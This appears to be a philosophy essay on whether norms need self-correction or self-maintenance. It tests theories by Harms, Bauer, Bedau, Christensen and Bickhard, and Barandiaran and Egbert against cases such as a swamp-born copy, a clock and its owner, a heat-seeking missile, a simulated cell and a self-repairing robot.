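If Ben left meat at Ann's door and she is angry because she hasn't found it, her indignation is mistaken. Harms's account can therefore allow for mistaken corrections, whereas Bauer's model could not easily do so for a thermostat whose sensor reads three degrees too low. Corrections can also be insincere. Trivers noted that people may feign indignation to extract a gift, or feign guilt to win back a friend they mean to cheat again. Selection could then favour mechanisms for detecting the pretence, adding further layers of enforcement.

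The theory bears on the necessity claim in two ways. First, Harms partly agrees with those who think that norms require correction. Harms stresses that most adaptations have no enforcing mechanism, so a weak heart breaks a rule of design but no norm, unless some mechanism evolved to signal that kind of failure. Second, the correction can come from outside the offender, as when Ann corrects Ben, and it can fail. If Ben shrugs and never shares again, Ann's indignation is as true as before. Bauer's model requires a process that is likely to restore the favoured state, whereas Harms requires only a signal that evolved to restore it.

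It is less clear why a signal with that role should turn a mere rule into a norm. With enough knowledge, a biologist could write a neutral description that was true exactly when Ann's indignation was true, and reading it would not make anyone feel bound to share. Harms answers that the normative force comes from the signal's role, which is to demand compliance, rather than from the fact it reports. This plausibly explains why people feel bound by norms, but it may not explain why they are bound, which is what the sceptic was asking. Harms presents the theory as an empirical hypothesis and admits that merely plausible stories about evolution are far too easy to invent.

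### A heart with no history

Theories that rely on history face a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson made famous in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules there form an exact copy of a living person. The copy's heart pumps as well as the original's, but it did not descend from any earlier heart. If functions come from selection, the copy's heart has no function, so a leaking valve would not be a malfunction, even if a cardiologist could not distinguish it from the same leak in the original person's heart. On Harms's account, the copy's indignation would be neither true nor false, because it would have no evolutionary history to give it a meaning.

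Some philosophers accept these conclusions, but less improbable cases raise the same difficulty. Tugby mentions sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with their flippers. Digging seems to be a function of the flippers now, whether or not natural selection originally favoured them for it. Burelli imagines a polar bear with a mutation that gives it many extra sweat glands. The mutation is deadly in the Arctic but keeps the bear alive at the equator. By the historical definition, cooling is not yet the function of the glands, though it will be if the bear's descendants thrive and spread the trait. Blocked glands would therefore be a malfunction in a distant descendant but not in the first bear. This result is awkward, though a defender of the definition can reasonably say that the first bear was only lucky.

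Explaining standards by history is more intuitive for artefacts. If the lightning also produced an exact copy of a clock, with hands that happened to point five minutes behind the local time, it would be odd to call the copy slow before anyone had used it to tell the time. This supports the reply that a clock's standard belongs to the people who make and use clocks.

The swamp person's body is different because it would sweat when hot and shiver when cold from its first minute. By Bauer's criteria, too high a temperature would be incorrect at once, even without ancestors. The leaking valve is harder to count as incorrect, since nothing in the valve stops the leak. But Tugby, like Nagel, bases a part's function on the goals of the whole system. The swamp heart helps keep the body's temperature and much else within the usual limits, so a leaking valve can count as a failure to contribute to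 those goals. Theories that base functions on how an organism maintains itself can give a similar answer.

This suggests a weaker necessity claim, that anything under a norm must either show persistence or belong to something that does. A weak heart is then not a counterexample, because it belongs to a body that corrects many of its own departures from target states. But the weaker claim gives up the idea that a thing's standard must come from its own behaviour.

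### Correction in the population

A defender of the stronger claim might argue that natural selection supplies the correction. Bauer counts selection as a counteractive constraint because it tends to restore the usual mix of traits after reproduction disturbs it.

Suppose that 100 animals in a population of 1,000 have weak hearts, and that offspring inherit the condition from a single parent. Animals with strong hearts leave one offspring each, while those with weak hearts leave one for every two animals. The next generation has 900 strong hearts and 50 weak ones, and the one after has 900 and 25, so the share of weak hearts falls from 10% to about 5.3% and then 2.7%. The population has moved back towards its usual state, although no animal's heart has become stronger. As with the excess of foxes, Bauer therefore applies the norm to the population first and to individuals only derivatively.

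That is a poor substitute for the ordinary judgement about a single heart. A doctor who calls a patient's heart defective does not mean that it contributes to an excess of weak hearts in the population. The correction also depends on present selection, whereas the heart's function depends on past selection. If surgery allowed people with weak hearts to have as many children as anyone else, selection would no longer act against the condition. By the standard of correction, a weak heart would then no longer be incorrect, even though surgeons would still be operating on it because it was defective.

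The two standards can also diverge in the other direction. Bauer cites a suggestion that the human heart gets its shape during development from the force of blood passing through an early, simple pump, not from inherited differences. Hearts of very different shapes tend to be lethal. These deaths keep the usual shape common, which is a correcting process but not natural selection, because the differences cannot be inherited. Bauer can therefore find a norm for the heart's shape, but a theory of selected functions cannot base one on selection between shapes.

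### The clock and its owner

If a clock's standard belongs to its users, the users may also supply the correction. Suppose a clock loses a minute a day and its owner sets it to the correct time every Sunday evening. If a child moves the hands back half an hour on Wednesday, the owner corrects that error on Sunday too. The clock and its owner together show persistence in the displayed time.

By Bauer's criteria, the displayed time then has a norm. This suggests that if persistence is the mark of a normative system, the normative system here is the clock and its owner together, not the clock alone. Bauer does not draw this conclusion, but it fits other devices. In a toilet cistern, a float opens a valve when the water is low and closes it when the water reaches the right level. *The Engineering of Purpose* notes that if the valve stops opening, someone has to refill the tank by hand after each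 use, taking care to add the right amount. The person is then doing the valve's job, with the same target level. It would be strange if low water counted as incorrect when a valve corrected it but not when a person did.

Treating the clock and its owner as one system does not account for every judgement about clocks. Suppose the owner dies and the clock runs on in an empty house, still losing a minute a day. Nothing will now correct it, but a visitor would still call it slow. A defender could reply that the visitor relies on a wider practice of timekeeping, in which people correct clocks. Harms offers a parallel in the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The choice of side is arbitrary, but if people have an evolved mechanism for enforcing whatever conventions they adopt, driving on the other side can be truly wrong. The reply is plausible, but it expands the correcting system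 from one owner to a whole society, most of whose members will never see this clock.

The owner's corrections may also aim at something other than what the maker intended. Many people keep a clock ten minutes fast so that they won't miss a train. An owner who resets the clock to ten minutes fast every Sunday treats the correct time as an error, although the maker designed the clock to show the correct time. These corrections reveal the owner's standard, but the maker's standard still applies.

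### A weapon with an unintended target

The same divergence can occur in a machine that corrects itself, such as the weapon in Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) that kills innocent victims against its designer's intentions. Suppose, for example, that engineers build a missile to follow tanks, but a wiring mistake makes it follow ambulances.

Suppose a missile designed to hit tanks is wired wrongly and follows ambulances instead. When an ambulance swerves and the missile turns after it, the turn reduces the missile's error relative to its target state but makes things worse by the engineers' standard. If a fin then jams and the missile lands in an empty field, it fails by both standards, because it has hit neither the ambulance nor a tank. The two standards therefore don't fit on a single scale from correct to incorrect. A theory that recognized only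 the missile's own corrections could not classify the wiring as faulty, because the wiring is what makes the missile follow ambulances so well.

The missile is wired wrongly because its makers built it to follow tanks, and this is true whether or not anyone can correct it. The engineers can recall it and change the wires, as the owner corrects the clock, which would bring its target into line with what they intended. Steering cannot do this. The missile and its engineers could therefore be seen as a larger system that includes a corrector. But suppose the engineers lose contact with the missile after launch. Nobody can then change its target, and it keeps correcting its course towards the ambulance. Its wiring is still wrong, so a standard can apply even when nothing is able to correct the fault.

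## Whether the missile's target is a standard for the missile itself

A heat-seeking missile chases an aircraft, corrects its course several times and falls into the sea when its fuel runs out. If pursuing a target flexibly is enough to put a system under a norm, the missile has failed by its own standard. The people who fired it have lost something, but it is much harder to say what the missile has lost. A fox that fails to catch a rabbit, by contrast, goes hungry, and it dies if it fails often enough.

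Many philosophers take this contrast to show that persistence and plasticity are not enough to make a system normative. Bedau thinks value is also needed. Others think the system must also have to keep itself in existence, as a fox does and a missile does not.

### Adding value to a marble

Bedau used marbles and pendulums to argue that no condition on a system's causes separates goal-directed systems from the rest. He then described two cases in which a marble is part of a goal-directed system. In one, a creature has a bowl-shaped organ with a marble-like object inside, and it keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl to find out how steady a surface is. The marble rolls just as it would in any other bowl, but now it has a function. According to Bedau, at least part of the difference is that its rolling benefits the creature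 or the people.

System-property theorists can reply that the marble example adds a correcting system as well as a benefit, because a creature that leans one way when the marble rolls the other is persistent with respect to standing upright. Bedau answers that a larger system is not enough, since a solar system with many planets, rings and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal. But such a solar system need not correct anything, however complicated it is, so it does not show that a system that does correct itself lacks a goal until someone benefits.

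A better test would be a system that corrects its behaviour without benefiting anyone. Suppose a heat-seeking device came together by chance on a lifeless planet and followed whatever hot object passed overhead. Bedau counts a guided missile as goal-directed, and allows that it may be enough for goal-directedness that someone merely believes or intends that a system's behaviour will be of value. Nobody on the lifeless planet has beliefs or intentions, so Bedau would have to say that the device has no goal, even if it matches the missile part for part. This is hard to accept as an answer to what the device is steering towards.

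Value is more helpful in explaining whom a miss is bad for. Bedau says that *X* is good for *Y* only if *Y* has interests of its own that do not depend on the value anyone else places on *Y*, and *X* promotes or is part of those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a vortex has no interests. A missile presumably has none either. On this account, the missile has a goal, but its success is good for the people who use it.

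Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and vortices do not would require a theory of value. The self-maintenance account can be read as an attempt to supply the relevant part of that theory.

### What a system must do to continue existing

In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard contrast a rock with a living cell. A rock is held together by its molecular lattice, which remains after the magma has cooled, so the rock does no work to stay in one piece. Splitting it produces two smaller rocks. A cell must take in energy to rebuild and repair itself. Cutting it at an arbitrary point usually stops the processes that hold it together, and it falls apart into its chemical constituents.

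Christensen and Bickhard argue that a cell's activity can succeed or fail in a way that matters to the cell, because the cell depends on that activity. A process is useful if it contributes to the system's continued existence, and there is dysfunction if a process does not get what it requires. For example, the heart supplies the blood flow that the body's cells, including the heart's own, depend on. Each process can vary within a certain range without disrupting the others, and its norm is to stay within that range.

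This account allows for degrees of failure. If the heart stops, every other process soon stops. Mild short-sightedness affects how a monkey forages and detects predators, but the monkey may compensate by listening more carefully. Christensen and Bickhard complain that, on theories of selected functions, both are simply departures from what selection favoured. They also argue that selection can't be the original source of norms, because a mutation must already be useful before selection can favour it.

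Christensen and Bickhard recognize that their account might seem circular. Critics said that cyberneticists explained goal-directed behaviour by feedback, and then explained feedback as regulation towards a goal. One could object in the same way that "self-generation" is already a normative idea. Christensen and Bickhard reply that self-generation consists of two physical conditions, doing work and holding together as a whole, and that each can occur without the other. In a missile, for example, the casing holds together as a rock does and the engine does work, but that work does not maintain the casing, the fins or the sensor. If continued existence set the missile's standard, hitting the aircraft would be one of its worst possible failures, because the impact destroys the missile.

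The reply removes the circularity but doesn't explain why a physical difference should give rise to a norm. Christensen and Bickhard derive the difference between functional and dysfunctional from the physical difference between a system that is far from equilibrium, such as a living cell, and one that has reached equilibrium. That difference has real effects, but so does the difference between a burning forest and one where the fire has gone out, and nobody infers that the forest ought to keep burning. Christensen and Bickhard could say that a fire, like Bedau's vortex, lacks the internal machinery with which a cell converts energy into useful forms and responds flexibly to disturbances. They would then have to explain why having such machinery makes a need a norm.

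### A simulated cell that can die

The account is easier to assess in a model where every quantity is known. Barandiaran and Egbert built one in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*. It has two main variables. *A* is the concentration of the chemicals that make up a simple metabolism, and *F* is the concentration of food. The metabolism turns food into more of itself, some of that reaction runs backwards, and *A* also decays. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, *A* changes at the rate

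d*A*/d*t* = 0.5 × *F* × *A*² − 0.075 × *A*³ − *A*

The three terms stand for growth, the backward reaction and decay. The table gives the rate of change for some values of *A* at two levels of food.

| | *A* = 1 | *A* = 1.5 | *A* = 3 | *A* = 5 | *A* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 1.4 | −0.38 | −0.18 | 1.28 | 3.13 | −1.60 |
| *F* = 1.0 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.53 | −1.88 | −14.40 |

When *F* is 1.4, the metabolism can settle into either death, where *A* is 0, or a living state, where *A* is about 7.57. If *A* starts above about 1.76, it moves towards 7.57, but if it starts below that, growth cannot keep up with decay and *A* falls to zero. When *F* is 1.0, *A* falls to zero from any starting point. A living equilibrium exists only if *F* is at least about 1.1.

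Barandiaran and Egbert call a combination of *A* and *F* *viable* if the cell would survive with the food held at that level. A combination is *precarious* if the cell would die at that level but more food could still save it. At *A* = 1.5 and *F* = 1.4, for instance, the cell is shrinking, but it would start to grow if *F* jumped to 1.6. In the *terminal* region, *A* is so low that food could not reach the metabolism fast enough to save the cell, perhaps because the membrane lets in only so much at a time.

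Barandiaran and Egbert derive the norm from the precarious region. For each point there, they work out the smallest steady increase in *F* that would bring the cell back to viability before it became terminal, and they call the set of these increases the *normative field*. A cell with little food needs a steep increase if it also has little metabolism, but a gentle one is enough if it has plenty, because it has more time. Unlike a simple line between life and death, the field allows for degrees of urgency and for mistakes that a cell survives.

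They then let the cell move. Like the bacteria that Lee and McShea measured, it runs while its food supply seems to be rising and tumbles when the supply seems to be falling. The cell compares the current value of *F* with the value 0.01 time units earlier, and a small random error sometimes makes the comparison wrong. Its behaviour follows the norm when it changes *F* in the direction the normative field requires, and goes against it when it changes *F* the other way.

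Barandiaran and Egbert show the tracks of three such cells, which started at different distances from a peak of food and ran for 5 time units. The first moved slightly the wrong way and turned towards the food when *A* was down to about 2, but it was too slow and died. The second began in the precarious region and wandered away from the food for a while before reaching the viable region. It then left that region and returned, so it survived two mistakes. The third also survived.

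The first cell was following its norm at the end, even though it died. In a second version of the model, the cell always moves directly towards the food, at a speed proportional to its distance from the peak. Barandiaran and Egbert call a precarious state *adaptive* if such a cell recovers from it and *futile* if it cannot. A cell that heads for the food from a futile state is doing what the norm requires, but it cannot succeed. This separates correct behaviour from successful behaviour, which is hard to do with definitions based on a system's record of success.

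The cell's steering depends only on *F*, not on *A*, so a cell close to death swims by the same rule as a healthy one. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the cell follows its norms blindly and that this may fall short of full agency. They suggest making the steering sensitive to *A* as well, and cite experiments that found such behaviour in many species of bacteria.

If someone deleted the metabolism from the program but left the steering, the simulated object would still swim towards the food, turn back when it went astray and reach the peak from many starting points. It would be as persistent and plastic as before, but it would have no viable region and no normative field. In this model, the norm depends on the metabolism, not the steering, and a heat-seeking missile resembles the cell with its metabolism removed.

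### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Most mistakes are not life-threatening, so survival seems too coarse a standard for much of what animals do. Barandiaran and Rama extend the account to behaviour. They suggest that a habit maintains itself, somewhat as a river deepens the bed that channels it. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But an animal has a web of interdependent habits and skills, and maintaining that web gives it standards besides bodily survival.

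Their three requirements for goal-directed behaviour concern how an action starts, adjusts and stops. The first, *initiation*, requires the goal to shape the action from the start. If someone out for a walk finds a 50-euro note and bends down to pick it up, only the bending down is directed at the note. The cause of the action may lie partly outside the agent. A missile can arguably meet this requirement even though somebody else launched it, since the direction of the heat source begins to shape its flight as soon as the sensor detects the heat.

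The second requirement, *modulatory execution*, is roughly persistence and plasticity. A walker compensates for loose stones and switches to another method, such as a different route, when the road is closed. A missile compensates for gusts and the aircraft's turns. A simple missile has no second method, though engineers could give it one.

*Meaningful termination* is a harder condition for the missile to meet. Someone who buys a ginger ale stops looking for one and finds a glass, while someone who fails to buy one may adjust and try again, try another shop, or give up and do something else. Barandiaran and Rama contrast this with a faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle endlessly, and with a robot that halts at the end of a task because its instructions have run out. A missile explodes if it hits its target and flies on until it runs out of fuel if it misses, but it doesn't go on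 to do anything because of the result in either case.

However, a worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and we would still say that the sting had a goal. The missile's behaviour would also not be hard to improve. A torpedo, for example, could circle and listen after it misses, attack again from another side and, after three failures, return to its submarine. It would then show every outward sign of the third requirement. Barandiaran and Rama would still call it goal-directed only in a derivative sense, because its goals come from its designers and are not part of an organization that the torpedo has to maintain. The torpedo therefore fails because it does not maintain itself, and the three requirements add little to the case against it.

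In a well-known experiment, an adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this ordinary mistake as a conflict between the practised movement towards A and the goal of getting the toy. The infant's life is not at risk, but its movement does not match its goal. A missile whose fin jams to the left while its sensor signals a turn to the right also has a mismatch between parts that normally work together. The supposed difference is that the missile's continued existence does not depend on resolving the mismatch.

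### A molecular shell that repairs itself

How simple could a system be and still have something at stake? García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, describe a hypothetical structure called an *autogen*, which resembles a virus that needs no host. It works in four steps:

1. Two catalysts each help to produce the other from molecules in their surroundings.
2. One of the reactions also produces molecules that fit together into a shell.
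3. The shell tends to form where the catalysts are most concentrated, so it encloses some of them. The reactions then stop, and the autogen is inert.
4. If something breaks the shell in a place with plenty of raw materials, the reactions start again and produce enough new molecules to close it.

Either process would end on its own, because the catalysts would drift apart and the growing shell would use up the molecules around it. Together, each provides the conditions the other needs. The arrangement can survive after new molecules have replaced the old ones, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon think the repairs benefit the arrangement itself.

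They distinguish *target* states from *terminal* ones. A terminal state is where things end up if nothing interferes, such as sugar spread evenly through tea or a thrown object at rest on the ground. Reaching a target state takes work against such tendencies, and the state must be of value to something that benefits. A missile meets the first condition, since it climbs against gravity and turns when it would otherwise fly straight. It seems to fail the second, because those who benefit are separate from the missile.

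One may doubt whether the autogen benefits either, since once its shell breaks among the right molecules, every step of the repair happens spontaneously, much as a marble rolls back down a bowl. But an autogen that did not close its shell would lose the ability to close it, whereas a bowl will return marbles to the bottom whether or not it has done so before. García-Valdecasas and Deacon base the autogen's normativity on this ability's contribution to its own continued existence. A missile's ability to steer does not depend on its steering well, and would last longer if the missile stayed in storage.

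*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which examines three minimal models of normative behaviour, proposes that a system guided by norms must do more than repair itself. It must detect and respond to local differences in how favourable its situation is, so that its behaviour follows a "value gradient". The autogen does not look for better places to be, so it appears not to meet this requirement. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell follows a food gradient, which is also a value gradient only because more food is always better in their model. A missile follows a heat gradient just as reliably, and the proposal excludes it only if heat is not favourable to the missile, which again raises the question of what makes anything favourable to a system.

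López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base their answer on how a system's parts wear out. The structures that organize a living system's chemistry act, decay and are replaced at different rates, and the system itself has to produce the replacements. They call this *autonomy*. They reserve *goal-directedness* for maintenance that favours the system's own viability, and *agency* for systems that also adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They deny that persistence is sufficient for agency. Flames, hurricanes and thermostats can keep to a steady or repeating pattern just as cells can, but the norms for doing so do not all come from the same source.

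By these definitions a missile is not goal-directed, since nothing it does in flight replaces its worn parts. This conclusion depends partly on how "goal-directed" is defined, and López-Díaz and Gershenson would not deny that the missile turns towards heat from many directions. They add that returning to a state does not settle where the norm for that state comes from.

### A bird, a salmon and a robot

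Barandiaran and Rama mention a migrating bird that keeps flying to its usual breeding ground although climate change has made it unfit to live in. The bird's flight is persistent and plastic, so if its target sets the standard, the bird succeeds when it arrives. On the self-maintenance account, we can say that arriving is bad for the bird, which is surely right. In the terms used for the simulated cell, the bird is moving against its normative field.

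Suppose a storm blows the bird off course and it comes down in a healthy marsh. It is better off there, but it has still lost its way. When we say it has lost its way, we judge its navigation by a standard that has nothing to do with its survival. Barandiaran and Rama can partly accommodate this judgement, because they allow behaviour to have norms of its own. But then an animal's behaviour can be correct by one norm and incorrect by another, and its survival no longer always decides whether it behaved correctly.

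Pacific salmon pose a different problem because they stop eating, swim upstream to where they hatched, spawn and die. If the only norm is to continue existing, a salmon that turned back to sea and lived another year would be doing better than one that spawned. Christensen and Bickhard can answer this because they count species as self-maintaining systems held together by reproduction. García-Valdecasas and Deacon can similarly say that the beneficiary is the lineage, which passes on its organization from one generation to the next.

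This answer explains why spawning is a success, but the beneficiary is the species rather than the individual fish. Defenders of the missile can argue in the same way. Christensen and Bickhard also count cities as self-maintaining systems, and a city under attack may depend on its missiles hitting enemy aircraft. If spawning can be correct because it helps to maintain a species, hitting an aircraft can be correct because it helps to maintain a city. The missile would then be under a norm as part of something larger, as a heart is. Neither the missile nor the salmon's last journey would have a norm of its own, but the salmon has other norms, such as those for its breathing, that come from its own survival.

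The third case is a robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low and replaces its worn wheels from a stock of spares. Unlike Barandiaran and Egbert's blind cell, it acts on its own condition, and it would stop working if it didn't. Is it a self-maintaining system?

One reason to deny that the target is a standard for the missile itself is that machines can stop working without falling apart. A robot with a flat battery could be recharged years later, whereas a cell that runs out of energy decomposes. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) derives normativity from this kind of physical precariousness and applies the idea to plasmas, so the material need not be biological. But precariousness cannot require constant activity, because the autogen does nothing while its shell is closed. A robot that had to keep replacing quickly corroding parts would be as precarious as many organisms.

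*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) distinguishes systems by whether their organization originates within them or comes from outside. This seems to exclude the robot, because engineers designed its repair routine. But if "originates" refers to the past, the self-maintenance account becomes a historical theory, and an exact copy of a cell produced by lightning would have no norms until it had a history. Barandiaran and Egbert state that their norms depend on a system's present organization, not its history. Defenders of the account would do better to ask what the system produces now. The robot installs its own wheels, but a factory makes them, along with the arm that installs them and the computer that controls the arm. The robot would have to make all of these itself before it resembled a cell in this respect.

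No principle seems to prevent an artificial system from having norms of its own. Barandiaran and Egbert write only that artificial systems' norms have *so far* come from designers or users, and López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that internal purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine. By their accounts, a robot that made all its own parts would probably have its own norms, but accurate steering alone would not give a missile any.

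### What a defender of the missile can answer

A defender can begin by separating correctness from benefit. Bedau's conditions explain when something is good for a system, but being under a norm requires only that the system can be correct or incorrect. The hopeful old man's false belief about cancer is incorrect even though it does him no harm. Likewise, a miss may break a standard even though it is not bad for the missile.

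Barandiaran and Egbert's own description of their cell supports this defence. They write that, because of random error in its measurements, the cell does not always make "a correct evaluation" of how the food supply is changing. Suppose a cell well inside the viable region misreads a rise in food as a fall, and tumbles. The normative field is zero there, so the cell has broken no norm of survival, yet its reading was wrong. The standard for the reading is whether *F* actually rose. A missile's sensor that reports heat on the left when the heat is on the right seems wrong in the same way, though the missile has no metabolism.

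A supporter of self-maintenance could reply that calling the cell's reading "correct" relies on the measurement's role in keeping the cell alive, or on the intentions of the people who wrote the program. The first suggestion is plausible for real bacteria, but it makes the missile's case depend on whether a measurement can have a role in steering alone, which is the point in dispute.

The defender can also ask why survival should have a special status. With *F* at 1.4, the simulated cell has two stable states, and nothing in the equation marks the one at 7.57 as success and the one at 0 as failure. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if goals were simply the states towards which systems tend, the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die, and they conclude that a goal must be more than such a state. The defender can agree, and add that the missile's target is also more than the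 place where it ends up, since the missile ends up at the bottom of the sea but uses its fuel to head for the target.

These answers show that the self-maintenance account needs a further premise, that only a system whose own existence depends on what it does can be correct or incorrect. Its supporters' reason for treating such systems as special concerns only what is good or bad for them. Without the premise, a thinner standard could apply to the missile's steering. A defender of this standard still has to keep it from applying to the marble, perhaps by requiring a restoring part that could be set wrongly, as a rudder can be held to the wrong side.

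The thinner standard has a drawback. If a technician reverses two wires so that the missile turns away from heat, flying away from the aircraft becomes correct, and nothing about the missile itself makes this a change for the worse. If the simulated cell were changed in the same way, so that it ran when food was falling and tumbled when food was rising, the standard for its steering would reverse too. But the boundary at 1.76 would not move, and the cell would swim away from its food and die.
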